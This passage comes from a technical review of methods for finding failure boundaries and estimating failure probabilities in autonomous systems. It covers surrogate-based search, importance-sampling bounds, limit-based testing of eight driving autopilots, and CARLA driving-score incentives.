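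For systems with repeatable verdicts, Moss and colleagues apply the weights to the surrogate instead of the real system. They lay a 500-by-500 grid over the scenario space, add up the likelihoods of the points where the surrogate predicts failure, and divide by the total likelihood of all points. This needs no further runs. But every verdict in the sum is a prediction, so a finer grid can't correct a region the surrogate missed. The method uses the uncertainty σ to guide the search, but not to put an error bar on the final probability.

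If verdicts vary between repeated runs, the method weights the observed verdicts instead and also gives a confidence interval. Moss and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that must find its position from noisy observations before it stops at a target. The agent failed to stop in 0.041% of 100,000 runs with plain sampling, and in about 9% of runs with the search. The test was closed-loop, but the starting position was its only parameter.

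### Test problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues first checked the method on three artificial two-parameter problems whose failure probabilities they could calculate. They compared the three rules with four ways of spreading runs over the space that ignored earlier results. Every method had 999 runs and used the same kind of surrogate, so only the choice of runs differed. The table shows the error in the estimated failure probability as a share of the true value.

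| Failure region | Three rules | Best of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| One region, mostly in unlikely scenarios | 0.7% | 26% |
| Two separate squares | 0.7% | 17% |
| Three smooth regions | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In the first problem, the surrogate from the best alternative was correct over more than 99% of the scenario space, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by a quarter. Its few errors lay along the part of the boundary closest to everyday scenarios, where errors affect the estimate most. Plain sampling from the operating model did even worse, producing no usable estimate after about 250,000 runs.

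The researchers also tested each rule alone on the two squares, with only 90 runs.

| Rules used | Error in probability | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 94% | 41% |
| Likely failures only | 22% | 71% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

Boundary refinement alone did badly because it can keep sampling near the edge of one square and miss the other. Most of the accuracy comes from exploration. The other two rules improve the estimate only slightly here, but they produce about seven times as many failures for an engineer to study.

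### The runway detector

The real application was a neural network that finds a runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The network is a perception system, not a controller, and it was tested open-loop. A flight simulator generated the images from two parameters, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The operating model centred the angle on 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5° and gave more weight to short distances. A run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

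The search made 999 runs and found 571 failures in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs, and would need about 17,000 to estimate a probability this small to within 10%. Moss and colleagues report that the work supplemented the certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

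The detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the main evidence that the estimate of 0.0058 is accurate comes from the method's results on the artificial problems. Moss and colleagues chose one of these problems because its failure region had a similar shape to the detector's. A stable estimate is weaker evidence, because the estimate can also stabilize when the surrogate has missed a failure region.

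The figure also depends heavily on the operating model. With a standard deviation of 0.5°, only 0.13% of approaches are steeper than 4.5°. With 1°, the share is 6.7%, so failures at such angles would count about 50 times as much. The map of the detector's failures would stay the same, so a tester with better flight data could recalculate the probability without new runs, as long as the map is accurate in the regions that contribute most to the new estimate.

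The failure probability of 0.0058 applies to single images, not whole landings. An aircraft that fails to detect the runway in one image may detect it in the next.

### Which errors the whole system can absorb

In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) study how a component's errors affect the safety of the whole vehicle. An error can be harmless, as when a car's object detector mistakes an animal for a pedestrian and the car still stops. Their method, MLCSHE, searches for the combinations of scenario and detector output at which a driving system starts to become unsafe.

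The search feeds made-up detector outputs to the rest of the system instead of testing a particular detector, so the result remains useful after someone retrains or replaces the detector. A safety monitor could compare the actual outputs with the boundary while the car drives and switch to a fallback when they come too close. The boundary may move if the planning software changes.

In the experiment, the Pylot driving system controlled a car in the CARLA simulator, and a run was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. Each run had 29 parameters. Seven described the scenario, including the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians, and the other 22 described the type and movement of up to two objects that the detector supposedly saw.

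MLCSHE splits this space between two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector outputs. It simulates combinations of members from both and gives each member the best score among its combinations. Each population then evolves separately, so a useful detector error can be tried with many scenarios.

The score doesn't assume a sharp line between safe and unsafe. It uses the share of unsafe runs among a combination's neighbours and rewards a share close to a chosen threshold, which was 10% in the experiment:

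score = largest distance from the threshold to either end of the confidence interval / 0.9

Lower scores are better. If the unsafe share is between 5% and 15%, the score is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. If it is between 40% and 60%, the score is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A combination with few neighbours has a wide interval and therefore a poor score. Sharifi and colleagues object that a DeepJanus pair may surround an isolated failure in an area where almost every run is safe. Such a pair would not get a good score.

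Each search ran 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each. MLCSHE found an average of 57.5 distinct combinations with a score below 0.10, compared with 18.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 0.5 for random search. Combinations counted as distinct if they differed from each other by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter score limit of 0.03, the genetic algorithm found a few and MLCSHE found none. MLCSHE therefore covers more of the boundary but locates it less precisely.

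The number of runs limits how precise these results can be. With a 95% confidence interval, a score below 0.05 requires about 160 neighbours, an eighth of all the runs, and a neighbourhood that large must cover a wide range of scenarios and errors. A score below 0.01 would require more than 4,000 neighbours, which is more than the total number of runs, so no method achieved one. The search therefore gives only a rough idea of where errors become dangerous, and a monitor based on it would need a generous safety margin.

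### A bound that survives a wrong surrogate

The estimate for the runway detector would be wrong if the surrogate were wrong. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate in a way that avoids this problem. They start with a set of initial conditions from which a controller should always succeed, according to a simplified model. They want an upper limit on the probability that the controller fails from this set in a more realistic simulator.

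In the first stage, a Gaussian process learns where the failures are. Most runs follow the Straddle rule and the rest are random. The smallest convex shape around the predicted failures becomes the failure-prone set. In the second stage, a share *α* of new runs comes from this set and the remaining 1 − *α* from the nominal distribution, which plays the role of the operating model. Each failure counts with its importance weight, and the weights can't exceed *W* = 1/(1 − *α*). For *N* runs in the second stage, the following bound holds with confidence 1 − *β*:

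failure probability ≤ *Z* + √(2*V* · ln(2/*β*)/*N*) + *W* · 7 · ln(2/*β*)/(3(*N* − 1))

*Z* is the mean of the weighted verdicts and *V* is their variance.

The bound remains valid even if the failure-prone set is in the wrong place, because all verdicts come from actual simulator runs, the weights depend only on distributions that the tester knows, and the runs drawn from the nominal distribution can still reach failures outside the set. A bad surrogate only wastes runs and loosens the bound. The guarantee does require independent runs, a sampling mixture fixed before the second stage, and a nominal distribution and simulator that match reality.

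The bound does not guarantee that the map's failure-prone set contains all the failures, or that most points in the set are failures.

The guarantee also takes many runs. With 999 runs, *α* = 0.15 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.01, so the bound could not have confirmed a failure probability of 0.0058. Renganathan and Booth make a related criticism of two-stage methods, that the runs used to train the surrogate don't count towards the estimate. Their own method uses every run for both training and estimation.

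Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two hand-written controllers. In the first test, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the simulated car could reach only 3 m/s². The failures formed a thin strip along the edge of the supposedly safe set, with a true probability of about 0.00845. The gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for plain sampling, so a gap one tenth the size took ten times as many runs instead of a hundred. This rate can't continue indefinitely, because the runs from the nominal distribution keep the variance *V* above zero.

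### Too many parameters

The second case was a quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state, where the fitted set missed some failures. With a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. Both bounds are valid, but 0.0005 is a small improvement for the work of building a surrogate.

Bayesian safety validation becomes difficult with even fewer parameters because of its grid. With 500 steps per parameter, two parameters give 250,000 points, but six give about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Random samples could replace the grid, but the surrogate would still need enough runs to predict the verdict throughout the space. With more parameters, the same number of runs leaves larger gaps, and filling them is hard because fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs.

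Larger gaps also make it easier to miss an isolated failure region. Renganathan and Booth always draw some runs from the operating model, which guarantees that the search will eventually reach every region. The guarantee holds as the number of runs approaches infinity, so we can't use it to tell whether a few hundred are enough.

The number of parameters matters less if only a few affect the verdict. Mullins added up to ten irrelevant parameters to a problem with three relevant ones. The ordinary nearest-neighbour search soon did no better than evenly spread runs, but a version that estimated each parameter's importance and shrank the unimportant ones lost only about 15% of its precision. This remedy doesn't help when a controller depends on many parameters at once. Dietrich and colleagues' bound still applies, since its formula doesn't contain the number of parameters, but it limits only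 how often the controller fails and doesn't show where.

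## Eight autopilots tested at the computed limit of safe driving

The searches so far find failures by running the controller. For simple driving maneuvers, a tester can calculate some limits beforehand. For example, the braking car needs 6.3 m to stop, whatever its controller has learned. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) compute which merging, lane-change and junction scenarios a car can physically handle, then compare that limit with where eight autopilots fail.

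### The limit for merging and crossing

The car under test approaches a road where other traffic has priority, and a second car is arriving on that road. A third car is stopped on the tested car's route, beyond the conflict point where the first two cars' routes meet. The tested car can wait before the conflict point or accelerate to reach it before the second car.

Li and colleagues order such cases by which safe policies they leave the tested car, where a policy is one complete course of positions and speeds. One case is at least as hard as another if every policy that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. Moving either the arriving car or the car ahead closer, speeding up the arriving car, or slowing the car ahead can only remove safe policies. So for given starting distances, the hardest case is the one in which the arriving car drives steadily at the speed limit and the car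 ahead stands still.

Three functions then determine what the tested car can do from a distance *x* and a speed *v*. *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*. *TA*(*x*, *v*) is the time it takes to cover the distance *x* while accelerating, and *VA*(*x*, *v*) is its speed at the end.

waiting is safe if *B*(*v*) ≤ *x*

going is safe if distance of arriving car ≥ speed limit · *TA*(*x*, *v*) and distance of car ahead ≥ *B*(*VA*(*x*, *v*))

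Suppose the car is 20 m from the conflict point, moving at 5 m/s, and can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s². The speed limit for the arriving car is 15 m/s. The car can wait, because it needs only 5²/(2 · 5) = 2.5 m to stop. If it goes, it covers the 20 m in 2.62 s (the solution of 5*t* + *t*² = 20) and reaches the conflict point at 10.2 m/s, where it needs 10.5 m to stop. The arriving car drives about 39 m in that time. Going is therefore safe only if the arriving car is at least 39 m from the conflict point and the car ahead is at least 10.5 m beyond it.

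The formula treats the cars as points, so at exactly 39 m both would reach the conflict point at the same moment. An earlier study, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), uses stricter limits. For merging, it adds the arriving car's full braking distance, which raises the 39 m to about 62 m if that car also brakes at 5 m/s². This is cautious, because the arriving car only has to avoid a moving car, not stop before the merge point. For crossing, the tested car has to leave a junction 24 m wide before the other car arrives. That takes 4.6 s in the example, so the arriving car has to be about 69 m away and the car ahead about 20 m beyond the junction. The computed limit therefore depends on the simplified model used, and an equally reasonable model can move it by tens of metres.

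### Impossible tests and tests that anyone passes

The limit helps avoid two kinds of misleading result. One is a false rejection, which counts an unavoidable failure against the autopilot, such as the braking car's crash at a gap of 2 m.

Tests that the tested car cannot pass are common. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents found by AV-Fuzzer, an earlier search tool. The analysis attributed 151 of them to the other cars. To avoid such tests, Li and colleagues give the tested car lower priority and enough room to stop, so it can always avoid a collision by waiting as long as the other cars obey traffic rules. The two thresholds for going determine whether it could also have gone safely, and so whether waiting was necessary or overly cautious.

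A false acceptance is a pass that gives no information about the autopilot. Suppose the car that starts 20 m from the conflict point keeps driving at 5 m/s without looking, and a crash requires both cars to be within 5 m of that point at the same time. It crashes only if the arriving car starts between 40 m and 80 m away. With starting distances drawn evenly between 0 and 300 m, this car would pass 87% of its tests. A useful test is therefore one that the car fails unless it changes speed.

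Testing at a computed limit can still accept an unsafe autopilot. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested an autopilot called InterFuser at a junction where the light turned yellow as the run began. Driving on was the right decision, and InterFuser passed 28 of its 30 tests. On closer inspection, they found that it also drives through red lights. It had the lowest failure rate at traffic lights of all eight autopilots, probably because it ignored the lights.

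### From hard cases to easy ones

Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing one case implies passing every easier one. If a rational autopilot crosses safely at the limit, with the arriving car at 39 m and the car ahead at 10.5 m, it will also cross safely whenever both cars are further away, such as at 50 m and 20 m. AlphaTest relies on the same kind of inference, assuming that each parameter makes a task harder in only one direction.

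The exact limit is uncertain, so a tester runs a few cases around it. Each case the autopilot passes also covers the easier cases, and together the passed cases cover almost the whole region where going is safe.

The inference also extends to ranges of speed, provided that a higher starting speed always gets the car to the conflict point sooner and faster. At 5 m/s, the example car can go if the arriving car is at least 39 m away and the car ahead is at least 10.5 m away. At 7 m/s, these minimum distances are 33 m and 12.9 m. Going is therefore possible at every speed in between if the arriving car is at least 39 m away and the car ahead is at least 12.9 m away, so a tester can cover a continuous range of speeds with a few tests.

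This reduction in testing depends on rationality. Apollo, one of the tested autopilots, had to change lanes at 5 m/s with another car 160 m behind in the new lane. It succeeded with the car ahead at 35 m, failed at every tested distance from 40 m to 160 m, and succeeded again from 165 m. A tester who took the pass at 35 m as proof for all larger distances would have missed these failures.

### Results for four modular and four end-to-end autopilots

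Four of the autopilots are modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning and control. They are Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0 and the autopilots built into the simulators Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns camera images, and in most cases laser scans, into a planned path or direct commands. These four count as learned controllers here, although InterFuser also has a conventional safety module that adjusts its speed.

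For the modular autopilots, the test program first varied the distances of the other cars from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, then added smaller steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. Searching for a change of decision works better here than searching for a change between pass and fail, because the failures can lie in a narrow strip between two kinds of safe behavior. Merging from a standstill, MILE waited safely when the arriving car was up to 7.5 m away, crashed at 10 m and merged safely from 12.5 m, unless the car ahead blocked the merge point. A tester who tried only 5 m and 15 m would see two passes and no reason to test the distances between them.

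The table gives the failure rates. In cells with two percentages, the first is for failures at the switch from waiting to going, and the second is for failures on cases easier than one the autopilot had passed.

| Autopilot | Merging | Lane change | Junction with yield sign | Junction with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4%, 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | never goes | 61.2% | 16.7% |
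| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%; never goes from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | never goes from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | always fails |
| InterFuser | 5.1%, 1.7% | 12.5%, 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | never goes | 60.3% | 16.0%, 7.3% |
| Transfuser | 6.8%, 4.2% | never goes | 71.5% | never goes |
| LMDrive | 2.5%, 4.9% | never goes | always fails | always fails |

Every autopilot failed at the switch in at least one kind of scenario. Often the autopilot overestimated how quickly it could reach the conflict point. All four end-to-end autopilots also failed on easier cases, but only one modular autopilot did. Where these failures on easier cases occurred, they made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests.

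Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merging tests, although it merged safely in harder ones. LMDrive, which is built on a language model, showed a similar weakness. It merged in front of a car 35 m away, but waited when a second car followed 10 m behind the first. The second car should make no difference to a driver who merges ahead of both.

These percentages don't estimate how often an autopilot fails in traffic, because the tests concentrate on difficult moments. The high figures at yield signs also come largely from rule violations. For example, InterFuser mostly crashed only when the arriving car started within 2.5 m of the junction. From 5 m to 25 m, it usually got through without a collision but broke the rule that two cars may not be in the junction at once.

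The two groups are hard to compare as well. Apollo and Autoware received the exact state of the world from the simulator, so their tests covered decisions and control but not perception, while the end-to-end networks had to interpret simulated sensor data. The end-to-end autopilots were also slow, with top speeds from 4 m/s (Transfuser) to 6.5 m/s (MILE and LMDrive), and Li and colleagues warn that low speeds can hide design flaws. Li and colleagues also had to estimate the limits from the autopilots' own driving, since these systems have no stated braking or acceleration rates. An autopilot that brakes weakly therefore gets a more lenient limit than its car's braking ability may justify.

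### Why an easier case can fail

A failure on an easier case looks like an inconsistent decision, but the detailed results suggest three different causes.

One explanation for the apparent inconsistency is chance. Each end-to-end autopilot made five runs per test, because the simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation. MILE's 7.3% at traffic lights corresponds to 11 of 150 runs. Starting from a standstill, it had 5 s to clear the junction before the cross traffic got a green light. It succeeded in all five runs with the car ahead at 200 m, but failed in two of five with that car at 400 m. MILE probably needs about 5 s, so small variations determine whether it passes. More repetitions would show that its chance of success is similar at both distances, and the inconsistency might disappear.

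Another cause is that the arriving car could react. The order of difficulty assumes that this car follows a fixed course, but in the experiments the tested autopilot also controlled it. Apollo, approaching a merge at 15 m/s, mostly went first when the arriving car was 65 m to 85 m away and waited when it was 90 m to 150 m away. Li and colleagues explain that the nearer car had no time to steer around the merging car, so it stopped and let the merging car in. The more distant car had time to move sideways within its lane and pass first. For the merging car, 65 m was in effect the easier case, even though it was well below the computed limit of 103 m, which assumes that the arriving car doesn't yield.

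Some of InterFuser's merging crashes have a similar problem. In five tests with plenty of distance, the tested car merged safely and stopped for the car ahead, and then the arriving car hit it from behind. Each crash happened in only one of five runs. InterFuser was driving both cars, so these are real failures of InterFuser, but the decision to merge was not at fault.

Some failures do repeat when the same test is rerun. InterFuser, waiting to change lanes with another car alongside, stayed safely in its lane at most distances from the car ahead. It crashed in all five runs when that car was 360 m away, but in none at 320 m or 400 m. A car 360 m away should not matter to a driver travelling at 4 m/s. Apollo's software failures during lane changes are another example, since they occurred with random behavior switched off. These isolated failure regions are the strongest evidence against inferring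 that a controller will pass easy cases because it passes hard ones.

The published rates may also understate the problem. When Apollo merged from a standstill with the arriving car 90 m away, it succeeded if the car ahead was 5 m to 30 m away but crashed if that car was 90 m or more away. These eight crashes account for the 0.8% in the table. They are listed there as failures at the switch, but they also meet the definition of a failure on an easier case.

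### Starting in the middle of a maneuver

Testers can save further runs if an autopilot is determinate, meaning that if it passes a test, it also passes when started from any state it went through during that test. It may still choose between policies, but when started partway through one, it has to continue in the same way. A test of one long braking maneuver would then cover all the shorter ones it contains.

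A car that always brakes at 5 m/s² has this property, but Apollo doesn't. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it stops in 50 m, including 20.4 m after it has slowed to 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m. The distances differ because Apollo limits how fast its braking can build up and takes 1.5 s to reach its maximum of 6 m/s², whereas a car that has slowed from 20 m/s to 15 m/s has already gone through that delay.

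Seven of the eight autopilots (all but LGSVL) lacked determinacy in braking, and all eight lacked it in acceleration. This can change whether an autopilot passes a test. Li and colleagues started the Carla autopilot at 5 m/s before a junction with another car 27.6 m away, and it crossed safely. At 2.7 m into that run, it was driving at 6.3 m/s, and the other car was 20.75 m away. When they started a new run from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed.

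The contradiction in the Apollo result comes more from how the tester describes a state than from Apollo itself. Position and speed leave out how hard the car is already braking. Adding deceleration as a third quantity would make the two runs at 15 m/s different states and remove the contradiction, but it would also add a parameter to the test. For a neural network with internal memory, the complete state could contain thousands of numbers, which would make this solution impractical.

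This also affects methods that start a controller mid-episode, as GenBo does when it places a car off-centre on a track. A controller that fails when started in such a state may behave differently when it drives there itself.

### Are strong guarantees impossible?

Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible for current autopilots, and that developers should design for rationality and determinacy from the start. They doubt that anyone can do this for end-to-end systems.

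Five of the eight autopilots failed the rationality test, so a pass at the limit can't replace easier tests of such systems. The other three (Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) had no failures on easier cases, but the tests ran with random behavior switched off or fixed, and a finite grid can't prove that a property holds between its points. The main difficulty with the method is that rationality would reduce the number of tests, but the only way to find out whether a network is rational is to test the easy cases too. Engineers might be able to prove that a hand-written planner is rational by analyzing its code.

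A tester can still check the easy region by sampling. If 7.3% of the tests there fail, 40 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If 1.7% fail, the same chance requires about 175 tests. Running that many is practical, but it would miss much rarer failures.

Whether a guarantee is strong enough depends on the target. Li and colleagues have in mind about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million hours (34,000 years) of driving without a failure. Statistical bounds like that of Dietrich and colleagues don't assume rationality or determinacy, so they can support weaker guarantees now. "Impossible" is therefore justified for a near-perfect guarantee from testing alone, but not for every useful guarantee.

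The evidence also covers only a small part of driving. All eight autopilots are open systems in versions at least two years old, and most came from research groups or simulator projects. A current commercial system could do much better or fail in other places. Each of the four kinds of scenario has a single conflict, with one arriving car and one car ahead, on clearly marked roads where the other cars obey the rules. Li and colleagues argue that most conflicts reduce to such elementary cases. This is plausible for a rational driver who considers only the nearest cars, but LMDrive's response to the second car shows that some autopilots don't drive that way.

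### ScenePilot: failures that physics allows a car to avoid

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "boundary" to mean a region instead of a line. This boundary band contains the scenarios that are physically solvable but that the driving system fails. For the braking car, it would be the gaps from 6.3 m to 7.3 m. Most other tools look for the band's outer edge, while ScenePilot tries to generate failures throughout the band.

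It trains a second car by reinforcement learning to cause crashes in the CARLA simulator, and scores the situation every 0.1 s in two ways. A small neural network, trained on earlier collisions, predicts the risk to the tested car. A feasibility score compares the lengthwise and sideways gaps between the two cars with the shortest distances in which they could brake. This score assumes instant reactions and full braking, and adds some credit for swerving. Training normally rewards risk, but whenever the feasibility score is below a threshold, or about to fall below it, training rewards a higher feasibility score instead.

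A negative score is supposed to mean that no combination of braking and steering can prevent a crash. The score is only an approximation, however, because it merges the two directions into one number:

score = 1 − √(lengthwise shortfall² + sideways shortfall²)

Each shortfall is a share of the required distance. If both gaps are only 30% of what the cars need, the score is 1 − √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.01, and the situation still counts as avoidable. Ruan and colleagues, however, assume that the tested car can brake at no more than 3 m/s². At that rate it needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, compared with 10 m at the 5 m/s² used earlier, so the method excludes as unavoidable some crashes that a car with better brakes could avoid.

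Ruan and colleagues compared ScenePilot with seven other scenario generators in eight kinds of traffic situation. Three controllers trained by reinforcement learning crashed in an average of 89.3% of ScenePilot's scenarios and 83.1% of those from the best alternative, ChatScene. ScenePilot also produced fewer situations with a negative feasibility score before the crash. Its collision rate is high partly because it comes from the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training episodes per route. The controllers were also easy to make crash because they observe only four numbers, one of which indicates whether a vehicle is in front.

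More capable systems crashed less often. In 100 unprotected left turns, CARLA's own autopilot crashed in 11%, TransFuser in 16%, and a simple rule-based driver in 77%.

Failures become rarer as the feasibility threshold rises and scenarios move away from the physical limit. During training, the collision rate was 38% with thresholds between 0 and 0.1, 26% between 0.1 and 0.2, 11% between 0.2 and 0.3, and 7% between 0.3 and 0.35. At 0.35, there were no collisions. Harder scenarios cause more failures on average, so the physical limit is a good place to start a search. But this average trend is much weaker than rationality, since even where the collision rate is 7%, passing a hard scenario doesn't guarantee passing an easier one.

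ScenePilot's scenarios were also useful for training. Ruan and colleagues retrained one controller on scenarios from eight routes and tested it on two others. Retraining on ScenePilot's scenarios cut its collision rate from 85% to 7%, while retraining on ChatScene's cut it to 13%. ChatScene's scenarios worked better for the two kinds of obstacle on the road, with collision rates of 5% and 2.5%, compared with 20% and 17.5% for ScenePilot's. For both tools, the researchers saved several versions during retraining and reported the one with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route. This makes the gains look somewhat larger than a tester should expect from a single retrained version. But cars stopping early can't explain most of the improvement, because an overall driving score that includes route completion also rose, from 0.53 to 0.90.

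## Failure-boundary profiles of driving agents and a warehouse robot

ScenePilot and the computed limits are both used to keep scenarios physically solvable. But a car can still respond correctly to an impassable road by stopping. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby deliberately include such scenarios. They vary one measured factor at a time, such as the width of a gap, and label each scenario by whether the controller should go or stop. They then produce a failure-boundary profile by measuring separately whether the controller tries to get through and whether it succeeds.

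They tested seven controllers, which driving benchmarks call agents, in the CARLA simulator. One agent, the expert, is a rule-based program that reads object positions directly from the simulator. The other six are learned. PlanT 2.0 also receives object positions, while TFv6, TF++, BridgeDrive, SimLingo and HiP-AD rely on simulated sensors. TFv6 and TF++ are successors of Transfuser, one of the eight autopilots in the previous section.

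### Two curves for one corridor

The test narrows the corridor between two cars parked on either side of the road through twelve widths, from 3.64 m to fully closed. The tested car is 1.84 m wide. Bulat and colleagues label a corridor as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 m, which allows 23 cm on each side for mirrors and clearance. Four of the twelve widths are blocked, and the widest of these is 2.07 m.

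A program builds each scenario, measures it and then checks in the simulator that the objects stay where it put them. This last check is necessary because, of 23 objects considered for another test, seven passed every calculation but then tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road.

Each agent drives at each width three times, with a different random seed for the traffic. The runs give two curves:

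commitment(*x*) = probability that the agent attempts the passage at width *x*

competence(*x*) = probability that the agent passes at width *x* without contact

In a closed corridor, an agent that stops and an agent that rams the parked cars both have a competence of zero, but the first has a commitment of 0 and the second a commitment of 1. Wherever commitment is higher than competence, the agent attempts passages that it doesn't complete cleanly. (If an agent gets through only after the time limit, the run counts towards commitment and is left out of competence.)

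The expert attempts the corridor only when it is at least about 3.14 m wide, and then always passes cleanly. TFv6 starts to attempt the corridor at 2.82 m and to pass cleanly at 2.84 m. HiP-AD starts to attempt it at 2.19 m and to pass cleanly at 2.51 m. Between those widths, a range of about 30 cm, it usually drives on and usually touches a car. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempt every width, including the closed corridor, but pass cleanly only from 2.90 m and 3.38 m, respectively. In one run, BridgeDrive pushed a parked car 55 m down the road.

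### The boundary as a probability of one half

The bisection at the beginning assumed that each width or distance has one verdict. If repeated runs can end differently, the boundary needs another definition. Bulat and colleagues place it where a curve crosses one half, and estimate this point by fitting a logistic curve to the runs:

probability(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*x* − *x**)))

Here *x** is the boundary and *β* is the steepness. For a factor that makes the passage harder as it grows, such as how far an obstacle sticks out into the lane, *β* has the opposite sign.

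Suppose the braking car makes three runs at each of four gaps. It passes none at 7.0 m, one at 7.2 m, two at 7.4 m and all three at 7.6 m. The best-fitting curve has its boundary at 7.3 m and a steepness of about 11.5 per metre. On this curve, the chance of passing rises from 10% at 7.11 m to 90% at 7.49 m, so the boundary is a band about 40 cm wide.

The researchers use a bootstrap to estimate how precisely the runs locate *x**. They repeatedly resample the runs at random within each width, with repeats allowed, and refit the curve each time. The interval that covers 95% of the resulting boundaries is the uncertainty of *x**. More runs would narrow this interval but not the band, because the band describes how the car behaves near its limit.

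Some sets of runs don't allow a fit:

- If every width below a certain point fails and every width above it passes, infinitely many curves fit equally well. The boundary is then the midpoint between the last failing and the first passing width. The expert's 3.14 m is the midpoint of 3.02 m and 3.26 m.
- If the fit doesn't converge, which can happen when only one width has mixed results, the researchers again report the last failing and the first passing width.
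- If the success rate never crosses one half in the tested range, they report no boundary. When all runs end the same way they call the curve flat and give an interval for its level. For an agent that attempts the passage in 36 runs out of 36, this interval is about 90% to 100%.

With three runs per width, these intervals can be too narrow. A car with an 80% chance of passing at a given width gets the same verdict in all three runs 52% of the time. Resampling three identical verdicts always gives three identical verdicts, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty at that width. The two widths around the expert's boundary are the nearest tested widths, not a confidence interval.

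A 50% pass rate is a convenient level for comparing agents, but it is too low for a safe operating limit. In the braking example, the fitted curve reaches 99% only at a gap of 7.7 m, and twelve runs are far too few to support that figure. Confirming a pass rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive passes at a single gap.

### How contact can score higher than stopping

The usual measure in CARLA is the driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines it for one route as

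driving score = percentage of the route completed · product of all penalties

Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60. Suppose a blockage is 40% of the way along the route. A car that stops there for good scores 40. A car that pushes past with one collision and finishes the route scores 100 · 0.60 = 60. With two collisions it would score 36.

The table shows what happened in the corridor. The driving scores are averages, and each agent made 12 runs at blocked widths.

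| Agent | Score, all widths | Score, passable | Score, blocked | Stopped at blocked widths | Touched the blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.5 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
| HiP-AD | 71.5 | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
| SimLingo | 67.8 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| TF++ | 65.6 | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| TFv6 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 62.7 | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |
| Expert | 59.2 | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |

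At blocked widths, SimLingo hit the blockage in every run but scored highest. That score puts it above TF++ and TFv6 overall, although it did worse than both at widths where the car could get through. If it had scored 39.1 at the blocked widths, as TFv6 did by stopping, its overall average would have been 63.4, below theirs.

Agents that hit the blockage don't always score higher, however. BridgeDrive also hit it every time and has the lowest average score there, perhaps because of repeated collisions. Yet in one closed-corridor run it scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1 with the same seed. The driving score at a blocked width therefore depends on how many collisions the simulator counts and how much of the route is left, neither of which measures whether the agent made the right decision.

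On long routes the same formula created the opposite incentive. CARLA reports that participants in its competition learned to end the run partway. If a car has driven half of a route without a fault, its score is 50. If the next quarter costs it one collision, the score drops to 75 · 0.60 = 45, so it does better by stopping. The competition changed the penalty in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

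penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

A vehicle collision has a coefficient of 0.70. In the blocked corridor, the new formula would give a score of 58.8 for one collision and 41.7 for two. It removes much of the reward for quitting a long route, but makes pushing past a blockage slightly more attractive, because even two collisions now score higher than the 40 for stopping.

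The score also depends on how the protocol treats slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 65.9 under a protocol that penalises slow driving and 73.9 under one that reports speed separately and allows more time.

### Decision accuracy

Bulat and colleagues propose a second summary that uses the labels:

decision accuracy = ½ · (share of clean passes where the agent should go + share of stops where it should stop)

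In the corridor, the expert stopped in every run at blocked widths and passed cleanly in half of its runs at passable widths, so its decision accuracy is ½ · (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. An agent that always stops gets 0.5, and one that always goes gets at most 0.5, because each contact at a passable width lowers its score.

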